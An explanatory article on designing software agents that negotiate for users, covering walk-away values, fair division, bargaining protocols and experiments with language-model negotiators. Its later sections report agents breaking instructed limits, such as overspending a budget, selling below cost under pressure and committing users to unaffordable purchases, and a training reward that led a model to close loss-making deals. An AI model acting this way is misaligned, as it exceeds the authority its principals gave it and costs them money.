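# Designing software agents that bargain for their users: walk-away options, take-it-or-leave-it offers and fair division

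## What a bargaining agent does and the terms used to describe it

A bargaining agent is a computer program that negotiates the terms of a deal for a person or a firm. It takes instructions, exchanges offers with the other side, which may be a person or another program, and ends with or without an agreement. Researchers have worked on such programs since the early 1980s. Many recent ones run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so they can negotiate in ordinary sentences as well as in numbers.

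According to Jennings, Faratin and colleagues in *Automated Negotiation* (2001), a bargaining agent must at least be able to make proposals and respond to them. Most of the difficulty lies in telling the agent what its user wants and deciding what it may commit the user to.

### Handing a negotiation to software

*Kasbah* (Chavez and Maes, 1996) described an online marketplace at the MIT Media Lab where people created agents to buy and sell for them. A seller filled in a form with the price she hoped for, the lowest price she would take and the date by which she wanted to sell. She also chose how steeply the asking price should fall over time, and she could require her approval before a deal became final. The agent opened at the hoped-for price and came down towards the minimum as the date approached. The paper's example of a seller with a deadline was a graduating student with a bicycle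 to sell.

Without the approval step, an agent's "yes" may bind its owner. Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, applied this rule when they tested a revised Kasbah with 171 symposium guests on 30 October 1996. An agent's offer committed its owner if the other agent accepted, and accepting committed the other agent's owner. In six hours the guests created 625 agents, of which 510 made deals. Some guests bought more than they could pay for, partly because the amounts their agents could offer weren't tied to the play money they had.

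The same gap is more serious when real money is involved. Realtid's *AI börjar shoppa loss* retells an anecdote that the founder of an automation company told CBS News, in which a customer's agent booked a $30,000 speaking slot in Davos that the customer could not afford.

Kasbah's users typed in numbers, but people often brief an *LLM agent*, an agent whose decisions come from a large language model, in conversation, which leaves gaps in what the agent knows. In *Project Swap* (2026), employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, and agents then traded books for them. Each employee also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with the employee's on 61% of pairs. Anthropic calls that surprisingly good for so short a chat, though random guessing would get 50%. The agents traded well, and the market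 fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they traded for.

### The bicycle example

A user asks an agent to sell her bicycle. If the agent makes no deal, she can sell it elsewhere for $300. A potential buyer could get an equivalent bicycle elsewhere for $400. For simplicity, suppose that the user and the buyer care only about money and that both outside deals are certain.

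The user is the agent's *principal*, the person or firm for whom it bargains. The buyer is the *counterpart*, the other side of the bargain, whether he haggles himself or uses software. Each side has a *walk-away option*, the best thing it can do without a deal. Negotiators often call this the BATNA, for best alternative to a negotiated agreement. The value of that option sets the *reservation value*, the worst terms that side should accept, which is $300 for the user and $400 for the buyer.

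A sale moves the bicycle from someone who can get $300 for it to someone who would otherwise pay $400. The $100 difference is the *surplus*, the two sides' total gain over their walk-away options. The price only determines how they split it. Both sides measure their gains from the *baseline*, the no-deal outcome, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point.

| Outcome | User's gain | Buyer's gain | Total gain |
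| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deal | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Sale at $290 | −$10 | $110 | $100 |
| Sale at $320 | $20 | $80 | $100 |
| Sale at $350 | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| Sale at $380 | $80 | $20 | $100 |
| Sale at $410 | $110 | −$10 | $100 |

A deal is *individually rational* for a party if it leaves that party no worse off than the walk-away option. The sale at $290 is not individually rational for the user, and the sale at $410 is not for the buyer. An outcome is *efficient* if no change could help one side without hurting the other. Having no deal is inefficient, since a sale at $350 would help both. Every sale is efficient, even the one at $290, which is a bad deal for the user. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) measures efficiency as the total value achieved divided by the largest total possible. When the parties can freely pay each other in money, the two definitions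 are equivalent.

Every price from $300 to $400 passes both tests, so the tests don't determine a single price. An even split of the surplus, at $350, is one of the many prices that pass.

How an agent picks a point depends on its policy. An agent with a *fairness-based policy* insists on the division that a stated standard of fairness picks out. If the standard is an even split, the agent insists on $350. An agent with a *payoff-maximising policy* seeks the largest expected gain for the principal alone, so its price depends on what the buyer will probably accept. Suppose the agent can make only one offer, and the buyer would accept $390 with probability 0.4 and $350 with probability 0.9. The expected gain is 0.4 × $90 = $36 from asking for $390 and 0.9 × $50 = $45 from asking for $350. Of these two prices, the payoff-maximising agent therefore also picks the even split. If the probability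 of the buyer accepting $390 were 0.6 instead, the agent would ask for $390, with an expected gain of $54.

### The bargaining problem

Theorists strip the story down further. A *bargaining problem* is a set of feasible payoffs plus a baseline. Write x for the user's gain and y for the buyer's. At a price p,

x = p − 300 and y = 400 − p, so x + y = 100.

The individually rational sales therefore lie on a straight line from (0, 100) to (100, 0), and the baseline is the point (0, 0). The buyer and seller can reach the other points in the triangle between them by leaving the outcome partly to chance. If they toss a coin to decide between a sale at $350 and no sale, each has an expected gain of $25, which gives the point (25, 25). The feasible set, leaving out deals that make somebody worse off, is every pair with x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 100.

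The mathematician John Nash gave the problem this form in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He showed that a few general assumptions single out one point in any such set, and that with money to share it is the point of equal profit, here $350. He also assumed that both bargainers are highly rational and equally skilled, and that each fully knows the other's preferences. In an actual sale, bargainers usually lack that knowledge. The user's agent cannot see the buyer's $400, and the buyer has good reason not to reveal it.

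Most deals also involve more than a price. In Nash's barter example, Bill and Jack own nine small objects between them and value them differently. If Jack swaps his pen (worth 1 to him and 10 to Bill) for Bill's book (worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack), Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3. Nine objects allow 512 different allocations, so finding a good one already takes some work. In the bicycle sale, a lock or a quick handover could be like the pen, worth little to the side that gives it and much more to the other.

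### Three protocols

A *protocol* is the set of rules for the exchange: who may send which message, when, and what ends the negotiation.

In a *single final offer*, also called a take-it-or-leave-it offer or ultimatum, one side names its terms and the other can only accept or refuse. If the buyer makes a final offer of $320, the user's agent gains $20 by accepting and nothing by refusing. Some protocols let the proposer make another offer after a refusal, but the other side can still only accept or refuse. Jennings and colleagues call that slow and inefficient, because the proposer doesn't learn from a refusal what was wrong with the terms or how far off they were.

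With *alternating offers*, a refusal comes with a counter-offer. The agent asks for $390, the buyer offers $320, the agent comes down to $370, the buyer goes up to $345, and they continue until somebody accepts, leaves or runs out of time. Each offer is a clue to the limit of the side making it. The economist Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1982 that if both sides lose something by delay, and each knows how much the other loses, theory predicts a single division, which favors the more patient side.

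*Sealed bids to an intermediary* replace haggling. Each side privately sends its limit to a third party, which computes a price or declares that no deal is possible. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) demonstrates an intermediary that is ordinary program code. The code takes the buyer's ceiling or the seller's catalogue price, whichever is lower, and sets the price halfway between that figure and the seller's floor. For a travel package with a ceiling of $1,000, a catalogue price of $1,050 and a floor of $910, the price is $955. The bicycle would sell for $350. If the user had advertised it at $380, the same rule would give her $340, which is $10 less.

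This rule rewards a false report. If the user's agent gives $340 as her floor and the buyer is honest, she gets $370. If the buyer also understates his ceiling, as $330, the two limits don't overlap and the bicycle goes unsold. Cognizant does not let the seller's language model choose the number, but whoever writes the seller's code could still inflate it.

Other sealed-bid rules remove the temptation. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so nobody can do better than by bidding what the item is worth to them. Albayaydh and Zhao ran such an auction 30 times with each of two language models. One model bid its exact value in every trial, while the other bid close to its value but matched it exactly in only 3.3% of trials. A designer therefore cannot assume that an LLM agent will bid truthfully just because that is its best strategy.

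The designer must choose the protocol, since the technical standards leave it open. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, specifies how one agent finds another and passes it a task, but not how the two should bargain. Albayaydh and Zhao compared free conversation with a fixed structure of offers and replies. All the structured negotiations ended in agreement, compared with about 97% of the free ones for one model and 93% for the other. With 30 trials per condition, that is a difference of one or two negotiations. Their better argument for structure is that an automatic check on each message before delivery made outcomes vary less with both models.

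### From Nash to language models

Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, in *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf*, trace the interest in negotiating programs to work by Smith and Sycara in the 1980s. In 1994 Rosenschein and Zlotkin sorted negotiation problems into types, and in 1998 Faratin, Sierra and Jennings published formulas for calculating an agent's next offer from the time left and the counterpart's behaviour. In 2001 Jennings and colleagues described three approaches. Game theorists work out what a fully rational agent would do, but this often takes too much computation. Designers of heuristic agents settle for rules of thumb that work well in practice. Others let agents support their offers with threats, promises and appeals.

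The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition later gave researchers a common way to test their agents. The agents bargain over several issues at once. Each starts with a formula for how much its side values every outcome, although real users do not have such a formula ready.

That may partly explain why so little of this work reached the public. Lopes, Wooldridge and Novais (2009), in *Negotiation among autonomous computational agents*, saw negotiating systems becoming "increasingly important and pervasive". Eight years later, Baarslag and colleagues found that truly autonomous ones were rare outside research. Trading bots and programs that place last-second bids on eBay ran unattended but followed simple fixed rules, and no agent could yet renew a user's mobile phone contract. Baarslag and colleagues wrote that the main obstacles included learning what users want without tiring them with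 questions, and earning their trust. Chavez and colleagues had met the trust problem in 1996, and made their agents simpler after early testers were uneasy about behaviour that was hard to predict.

Agents that bargain in language came from a separate line of research. In 2017 Lewis and colleagues trained models to divide a bundle of items through written dialogue. In 2022 a team at Meta reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and betrayals, by combining a language model with a separate planning module. General-purpose language models have since let people set up a negotiator by giving it written instructions. Such an agent can also argue for its price. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes this change as a move from numerical bidding to persuasion.

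Free text can leave it unclear whether a message like "I could probably do $340" is an offer. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by putting offers in a structured format and letting the conversation run alongside.

### What agents do in 2026

Consumers mostly encounter these agents as shopping assistants. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* reported on 10 November 2026 that Meta, OpenAI and other companies were rolling out agents that shop on a consumer's instructions, and that retailers might not cooperate. Some agents go beyond finding and paying for a product and offer to haggle. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a columnist recounts how Meta's agent Muse found a cheaper plan from the columnist's internet provider, then offered to phone the company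 and ask for its retention team.

Albayaydh and Zhao, who mention PayPal's tools for merchants, report that more than 150 organisations had adopted A2A by 2026. A2A is a messaging standard, so the figure doesn't show how many of them let agents settle a price. Cognizant, which has its own remedy to promote, wrote in September 2026 that agents able to complete transactions are "not practical yet", partly because people do not trust them to negotiate binding prices. Trials have gone further. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reported that in one Anthropic trial in December 2025, agents closed 186 deals for 69 employees without checking in.

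The rules of conduct for bargaining agents are still unsettled. 凤凰网科技's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese report of 19 October that relays the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers serve a client while keeping the outcome fair. The company is also weighing how often an agent should consult its user, and has explored a signed document setting out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic declined to comment.

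### The decisions a designer faces

Whoever specifies the agent that sells the bicycle has to settle the following, roughly in this order:

1. Where the agent should walk away. $300 looks obvious, but the other sale might fall through or take a month.
2. How to hold the agent to that limit when the counterpart is persuasive and the language model makes mistakes.
3. How to answer a final offer, and when to make one. Should the agent take $310?
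4. Where to open and how fast to concede when there are several rounds.
5. What counts as a fair split, which requires a baseline as well as a rule for dividing the surplus.
6. Whether to aim for that split or for the highest payoff.
7. What the agent may say, what it may sign, and when it must go back to the user.
8. How to test all of this before release, and how to keep testing it afterwards.

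## Working out the user's walk-away point

The bicycle example has so far assumed that the user knows she can get $300 elsewhere. Few users have such a figure ready. They have a few options of differing quality, and someone must turn these into a number before the agent starts to bargain. Leaving that to the language model is risky. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) cites an experiment by Chen and Huang in which models bargaining as suppliers behaved stably only when their instructions set an explicit minimum profit.

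### Listing and valuing the alternatives

The agent first lists everything the user could do if this buyer went away. It then assigns each alternative a dollar value, after subtracting its costs and allowing for delay and the chance that it falls through. The walk-away option is worth the highest of these values.

Suppose the user has three alternatives. A bicycle shop will pay $270 today, but the trip costs her $5. A colleague says he will pay $340 in four weeks if she holds the bicycle for him. She thinks he is as likely to change his mind as to pay, and each week of waiting costs her $6 in storage and inconvenience. She can also keep advertising to other buyers, which is worth $300 by the calculation below.

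| Alternative | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sell to the shop | $270 − $5 | $265 |
| Wait for the colleague, and advertise if he backs out | 0.5 × $340 + 0.5 × $300 − $24 | $296 |
| Advertise now | see below | $300 |

The colleague's $340 is only her second-best alternative, though she would probably mention it first if somebody asked what she could get for the bicycle.

Her reservation value is the $300 plus any cost that she bears only if she sells to this buyer. If the website charges her $10 for the sale, she should accept no less than $310. The running example has no such costs, so her reservation value is $300. The agent can use that figure to decide when to leave, but the figure isn't necessarily the right baseline for judging whether a split is fair.

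These calculations use averages, which suit a user who doesn't mind some risk. For a user who does mind, such as one who needs rent money by Friday, the agent can ask what smallest guaranteed amount she would accept instead of the uncertain alternative. If she would take $280 today rather than keep advertising, but no less, her reservation value is $280.

### When the alternative is to keep looking

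Most people selling a used bicycle have no firm second offer, only a chance of finding one. A short calculation gives the value of that chance.

Say that each further enquiry takes $12.50 of the user's time and brings one offer, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from $250 to $350. She has an offer of r dollars and wonders whether to try once more. The chance that the next offer beats r is (350 − r)/100. When it does, it beats r by half the remaining gap on average, which is (350 − r)/2. Multiplying the two gives

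expected excess of the next offer over r = (350 − r)²/200.

Her reservation value is the r at which this excess just pays for the enquiry:

(350 − r)²/200 = 12.50, so (350 − r)² = 2,500 and r = 300.

If she has an offer of $280, one more enquiry has an expected gain of $24.50 and takes $12.50 worth of her time, so she should keep looking. If the offer is $320, the expected gain is only $4.50, so she should sell. Labour economists apply the same rule to job seekers and call the resulting threshold a reservation wage.

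We can check the answer by working out what she ends up with under different limits. If she takes the first offer of $300 or more, she needs two enquiries on average, because half of all offers qualify. Those enquiries cost $25 in total, and the offers she accepts average $325, so she is left with an average of $300.

| Lowest offer she accepts | Average price | Average cost of enquiries | What she keeps |
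| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $260 | $305 | $14 | $291 |
| $280 | $315 | $18 | $297 |
| $300 | $325 | $25 | $300 |
| $320 | $335 | $42 | $293 |
| $340 | $345 | $125 | $220 |

For offers spread evenly from a to b and a cost of c per offer, the limit is r = b − √(2c(b − a)), as long as r is at least a. A lower cost raises the limit. If the agent does the searching itself and the cost per offer drops to $2, the user should hold out for $330.

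That saving may not last once everybody has an agent. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a simulated market in which customers' agents write to service providers. When every customer had an agent, the providers received five times as many requests and their response rate fell from 48% to 2%. The c in the formula is the cost per offer received, so it includes the cost of unanswered messages. If a message costs 50 cents, each reply costs about $1 at the higher response rate and $25 at the lower one. With the same spread of offers, the user's limit would drop from about $336 to about $279.

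The weakest part of the calculation is the range of offers, which somebody has to estimate. Prices of completed sales are better evidence than asking prices, since a seller can ask for $350 without getting it. If the first four offers are all below $250, the range was wrong, and so was the limit calculated from it.

### Why a budget is the wrong limit

The buyer has $500 to spend and can get an equivalent bicycle elsewhere for $400, so his agent should walk away from any price above $400. If the agent treats $500 as its limit, it may pay $450 without detecting a conflict with its instructions, though he would have saved $50 by going to the other seller.

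A buyer's reservation value is the most he should pay, which may be less than his budget. It is the lowest of three figures: the price of the best alternative, what the bicycle is worth to him compared with having none, and the budget. If he had only $350 in the bank, he couldn't buy the $400 bicycle, so his limit would be $350, or less if owning a bicycle was worth less than that to him.

People easily confuse a budget with a walk-away point because the budget is the number they know. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a marketplace trial held in December 2025, each agent had $100 to spend. One agent looking for a bicycle announced in its opening post that it had up to $100 for the right one. It bought a ten-year-old folding bicycle in need of repair for $65. In another run of the same market, with a weaker model selling, the same buyer got the same bicycle for $38. The $100 budget didn't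 help the agent judge whether either price was good, and an agent that knows only a generous budget may well overpay.

The agent also needs to check that the two bicycles are equivalent. If the $400 bicycle comes with a shop warranty that the buyer values at $30, and the user's bicycle comes without one, the buyer should pay at most $370 for the user's bicycle.

### One threshold for deals with several terms

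The warranty shows why a limit on price alone is not enough. Suppose buyers ask the user to deliver the bicycle, to pay for repairs during the first 30 days, or to wait for the money. Delivery costs her $15 in time. The repair promise costs her $8 on average, if there is a 10% chance of an $80 repair. Waiting costs $6 a week, as before. The agent can then score any offer as

score = price − 15 (if she delivers) − 8 (if she promises repairs) − 6 × weeks of waiting.

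The score is the offer's value to her in dollars, so the threshold of $300 applies to every combination of terms.

| Price | Delivery | Repair promise | Wait | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $305 | Buyer collects | None | None | $305 | Acceptable |
| $316 | User delivers | None | None | $301 | Acceptable |
| $325 | User delivers | 30 days | 1 week | $296 | Refuse |

She should refuse only the offer with the highest price. The agent can also use the scores to decide which trades to propose. It should offer the repair promise to any buyer who will pay more than $8 extra for it.

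Her walk-away option needs a score on the same scale. The $300 figure is based on the assumption that other buyers would collect the bicycle and pay at once. If most of them also wanted delivery, her threshold would be lower.

Adding up terms works only if the cost of each one doesn't depend on the others. If the user drives past the buyer's house every Saturday, delivery costs her nothing that day and $15 on other days, so the agent should score "delivery on Saturday" as a separate term. The user won't drop some demands at any price, such as getting the money before she hands over the bicycle. These belong in the instructions as fixed rules. But it is worth testing whether a demand is really fixed, because a user who says "cash only" may accept a bank transfer for another $20, which makes the demand a $20 term.

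Ordinary code should do this arithmetic. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations in which nine language models bargained over contracts that combined a quantity with a payment. Although the instructions included the formulas for each side's payoff, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of their negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest group never did.

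### When to recalculate

The agent should recalculate the reservation value when the walk-away option changes. If another buyer makes a firm offer of $320 on the same terms, the limit rises to $320. If this buyer finds a crack in the frame, other buyers would find it too. If that lowers the range of offers to $200–$300, the same formula gives a limit of $250.

Much of what happens during the bargaining is irrelevant to the limit. A buyer who says he has only $280 has told the agent nothing about what other people would pay. Three hours of haggling don't change the limit either, since the user won't get that time back however the negotiation ends. A buyer's claim that similar bicycles sell for $250 would matter if it were true, so the agent should check it against completed sales before changing the limit.

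A user's limit falls gradually as a deadline approaches. Suppose the user is moving house and has time for three more enquiries, after which she must sell to the shop for $265. With no enquiries left, her limit is $265. With one left, she can expect $265 plus an excess of (350 − 265)²/200 = $36.10, less $12.50 for the enquiry, so her limit is about $289. The same calculation gives $295 with two enquiries left and $298 with three. An agent with a fixed limit of $300 would refuse an offer of $290 on the last day, leaving her with $265 from the shop.

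A designer should calculate the user's limit from the user's real cost of waiting. Liang and Xu point out that an agent's instructions can state a different degree of patience, and that this setting strongly affects who gets the better price. It accounted for 90% of the variation that their experimental conditions produced in the split. However, each agent knew the other's setting, which would rarely be true in a market. A designer can choose the stated patience for its effect on the price, but telling an agent to act patiently doesn't reduce the user's storage costs.

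### Getting the figures from the user

All of this needs information that only the user has, and most users won't fill in a long form to sell a bicycle. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes. According to Anthropic, it asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. That was enough for agents to trade hundreds of household items, and most participants were satisfied. Anthropic doesn't list any question about what an employee would do with an item if no colleague bought it, though the item's reservation value depends on the answer.

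The interviews also missed things nobody thought to mention. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent couldn't check with him first, an arrangement Anthropic says it wouldn't recommend outside an experiment.

The prices people gave mattered more than the tone they asked for. Sellers who wanted an aggressive agent got about $6 more per item sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic controlled for asking prices, the effect of the aggressive instructions was no longer statistically significant. If an interview can last only ten minutes, most of it should cover prices.

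Free text seems to be a better source of a user's preferences than a form. In the simulation that Strange Loop Canon describes, each customer had hidden weights on six attributes of a service provider. A standard form revealed only a few coarse priorities, and matches improved when a language model read the customers' free-text descriptions instead. Most of the gain came from the model's reading of the original text rather than from follow-up questions, contrary to what the essay had predicted. The essay suggests that its prompts may be the reason. The customers were also simulated, whereas real users leave out facts they consider obvious, such as owning a snowboard, and a model can't recover those by reading carefully. The agents in Anthropic's book market also lacked information about their users after a short chat.

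For a reservation value, a few follow-up questions are worth the trouble because each can catch a particular mistake:

| Question | Mistake it can reveal |
| --- | --- |
| What will you do with the bicycle if nobody here buys it? | The limit has no alternative behind it. |
| Where does that number come from? | It is the price she once paid, or the price she hopes for. |
| Has the other buyer left a deposit? | The alternative may fall through. |
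| It's your last day and the best offer is $290. Do you keep the bicycle? | She would abandon the limit in practice. |
| Would you pay $450 here if the same bicycle cost $400 down the road? | A buyer has given his budget as his limit. |
| Would you take $10 less from someone who collects today? | The limit ignores the other terms. |

Suppose the user says her limit is $350 because she paid $600 for the bicycle, but when asked about the last day, she says she would take $300. The agent should show her both answers and let her resolve the conflict. If a user has no figure in mind, the agent can ask whether she would sell at $300, then at $275 if she says yes or $325 if she says no, and keep halving the range. Three such questions narrow a $100 range to $12.50. Her answers are still guesses, and she may decide differently when a real buyer is waiting.

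### How the user's wording affects the result

Two users with the same limit can still get different prices. In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra asked each participant to write one set of instructions for an agent negotiating to buy a used car and another for an agent negotiating to sell it. The car was a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it. Everyone had the same walk-away options. A seller without a deal got a trade-in value of $18,000, and a buyer without a deal paid a dealer $22,000.

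That left a surplus of $4,000. Each participant's bonus was their average surplus in the two roles divided by 1,000, so someone whose agents won half the surplus each time got $2. Participants could run unlimited practice negotiations before submitting their final text. Since everyone had the same limits and goal, differences in taste or circumstances should not have affected the results.

The results still varied widely, with clusters at zero surplus and at an even split. Some of that variation is chance, since a language model can produce different outcomes from identical instructions. But a numerical representation of the instructions' text accounted for 63% of the variation. Measured characteristics of the people who wrote the instructions accounted for about 16.9%, although the agents had no information about those characteristics. In *Agentic Interactions*, his notes on Imas's talk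 of the same title, Bronevetsky (2026) puts the share linked to the individual writer at 73%. These percentages overlap, so they can't be added together.

Imas and colleagues also had people negotiate over the car directly. Their outcomes varied about as much as the agents' did, or somewhat less. According to Bronevetsky, men and women got different results in both settings, but the gap reversed between them. Haggling well is evidently a different skill from writing good instructions for an agent that haggles. Imas and colleagues call the second skill "machine fluency" and warn that it could become a new source of inequality.

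Project Deal seems to point the other way, since the style of instructions made little difference there and the choice of model made more. Imas and colleagues found that better models changed little. This may be because Anthropic's employees only answered an interviewer's questions, and their answers went into a prompt that Anthropic set up, while the car negotiators wrote the whole prompt themselves, which left more room for their habits to matter. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports a much larger competition in which people also wrote their own prompts. Liang and Xu count 286 prompt writers and 182,812 negotiations in it, and note that it identified prompt strategy as a central influence on results.

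This gives designers a reason to take facts from the user but control the wording themselves. The user supplies her alternatives, costs and deadline, and a tested template turns them into instructions for the agent. Participants in the car experiment had unlimited practice and still ended up far apart, so practice runs alone won't close the gap.

The template also needs more than a limit, because an agent given only a $300 minimum has no instruction to try for $350. According to Bronevetsky's notes, Imas and colleagues used bare minimum and maximum prices as an example of a bad prompt, and a full description of strategy and goals as an example of a good one.

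### Stating the limit too high or too low

Even a careful interview will produce a somewhat inaccurate estimate of the user's limit. Suppose the least she would truly accept is $300. If the agent's estimate is $280, it may accept $290 and lose her $10. If its estimate is $320, it may refuse $310, which also loses her $10. For a single offer, the two errors look equally bad.

The losses from setting the limit too low and too high are no longer equal when the agent applies the same limit to one buyer after another. In the search example, a limit that is $20 too low costs the seller about $3 on average, and one that is $20 too high costs her about $7. A limit that is $40 too low costs her $9, while one that is $40 too high costs $80 because she waits so long for an offer above $340. If the limit is above $350, she never sells.

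There are also reasons to set the limit higher. Accepting an offer may bind the user at once, while a mistaken refusal can often be corrected in time. Liang and Xu cite Kirshner and colleagues, who found that language models are more inclined than people to reach agreement, so an agent is likely to accept the low offers that a low limit allows. A low limit can also reduce the price of a deal that would have happened anyway. Under the halfway rule for sealed bids, if the buyer's ceiling is $400, stating a limit of $280 instead of $300 lowers the price from $350 to $340.

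A designer who has to round should therefore round up slightly when there is one buyer and acceptance is final, and round down when the agent will go through many buyers unattended. There is less need to round if the user can answer a message. If she is sure only that her walk-away option is worth between $285 and $315, the agent can refuse anything below $285, treat anything above $315 as acceptable, and ask her about offers in between.

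## Keeping the agent within its limits

The user's agent now has a limit of $300 for the bicycle. The easiest way to impose it is to write "never sell for less than $300" in the model's instructions. Language models usually obey such an instruction, but two large sets of experiments show that they sometimes don't, and that some counterparts can make them much more likely to break it.

### Buyers that overspend

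Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an experiment in which Sandy Pentland, Jiaxin Pei and colleagues had language models haggle over real consumer products. The researchers told the seller not to go below the wholesale price and the buyer not to exceed its budget. Budgets ranged from above the retail price to below the wholesale price, where the right outcome was no deal. The buyer's instructions repeated the ban on overspending three times, but one agent with a budget of $500 still bought an iPhone for $900.

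| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

The weakest models did worst, but ability doesn't explain the whole ranking. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, overspent less often than o3, which reasons far better. At o3's rate, a firm that ran 1,000 such negotiations a month would overspend in about 27 of them.

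*Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that Qwen2.5-7B, when buying, never exceeded a high budget but exceeded a medium one in 18.7% of cases and a low one in 20.2%. The result for high budgets is little evidence that it respects limits, because a seller that starts from the retail price has no reason to ask for more than such a budget. When selling, the model made a loss in almost 18.5% of its negotiations with buyers who couldn't afford the wholesale price.

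Large budgets caused a different problem. Many agents accepted the seller's price as soon as it fell within the budget, so the average discount shrank as the budget grew. The gap between the largest and smallest average discounts was nearly 9 percentage points, or about $90 on a $1,000 phone. Some agents even paid more than the retail price. Their instructions allowed this, because the researchers had set no limit except the budget. A reservation value would have ruled those purchases out.

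Weaker agents also lost money in deals that broke no limit. Compared with negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, weaker buyers facing DeepSeek-R1 paid up to about 2% more, and weaker sellers received up to 14% less. Stanford HAI describes the 14% as lost profit, but it is a fall in the sale price, so profit could fall by much more. One of the products was a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale price of $21,596. At the average discount DeepSeek-R1 gave as a seller, about 6%, the dealer would make $3,750. At GPT-3.5's average of about 17%, the dealer would make $715.

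Some of the recorded breaches may be measurement errors, because the agents haggled in free text and the researchers relied on language models to judge whether the buyer had accepted and to extract the price. The researchers also did little to tune the instructions, and their newest models date from the first half of 2025, so newer models may well do better. Liang and Xu's strongest group, for instance, never accepted a loss-making contract.

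### Sellers that give way under pressure

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann and colleagues made it clear what counts as a deal. Their agents act only through *tool calls*, commands that the surrounding program recognises and carries out. An agent can look up past prices, send a message, make an offer, accept or reject one, wait, or quit. Only the commands for making and accepting offers can create a deal.

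Five models each negotiated as buyer and as seller against every model, including themselves, over the same 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. For 200 of the products, the seller's limit was higher than the buyer's, so no price could suit both and the agents should have left without a deal. Each agent's instructions included its limit and a procedure for checking it: recall the limit, calculate the gain, and only then decide.

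When a gain was possible, every model broke its own limit in less than 1% of negotiations. When no gain was possible, buyers still did so in at most 0.4%, but sellers reached 2.3%. Nearly all of the sellers' losses came from facing one opponent, o3:

| Seller | Sold at a loss, average over all buyers | Sold at a loss when o3 was the buyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.9% | 9.5% |
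| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| o3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Each average covers 1,000 negotiations, 200 with each of five buyers. GPT-4.1's average of 2.3% therefore represents 23 loss-making sales, all of them to o3 (11.5% of their 200 negotiations). The two Gemini models also never sold at a loss to any of the other four buyers. A designer who tested GPT-4.1 only against those four would have seen no loss-making sales.

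Bergemann and colleagues suggest that o3 put weaker sellers under pressure that stronger ones resisted. DeepSeek-V3 doesn't quite fit this explanation, because it won the smallest share of the surplus of any seller but rarely gave way to o3. Getting a good price and keeping to a limit seem to be partly separate skills, so a designer can't infer one from the other.

An agent that avoids a bad deal can still fail to walk away. In the shopping experiment, weaker buyers with low budgets often kept asking for discounts after the seller had named its lowest price, until they ran out of rounds. This wastes computing time and may keep the user from turning to another seller.

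### Training an agent to walk away

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to bargain. They first had DeepSeek-R1 negotiate with itself and trained the small models to imitate its side of the transcripts. They then used reinforcement learning, with the small models practising against GPT-4.1. A model attempted each negotiation eight times, each attempt received a score, and the training reinforced what the model had done in the attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

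Imitation worked well, and reinforcement learning undid most of it. These are the results for Qwen3-8B as a seller:

| Stage | Loss-making sales to GPT-4.1 when no gain was possible | Loss-making sales to o3-mini when no gain was possible | Share of the surplus won from GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 4.0% | 4.0% | 33% |
| After imitation | 0.5% | 0.25% | 61% |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.0% | 6.5% | 32% |

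The cause was the score, which gave an attempt points for well-formed commands, consistent offers and the share of the surplus that the model won. Walking away earned no surplus points, and neither did selling at a loss. If a buyer could pay at most $280 for the bicycle, for example, refusing him and selling to him at a $20 loss would both score zero for the outcome. The consistency points didn't discourage such sales, because they depended on whether the agent had accepted or proposed something worse than an offer already refused, not on whether it had kept to its limit. The model learned to close deals because closing sometimes earned surplus points and walking away never did.

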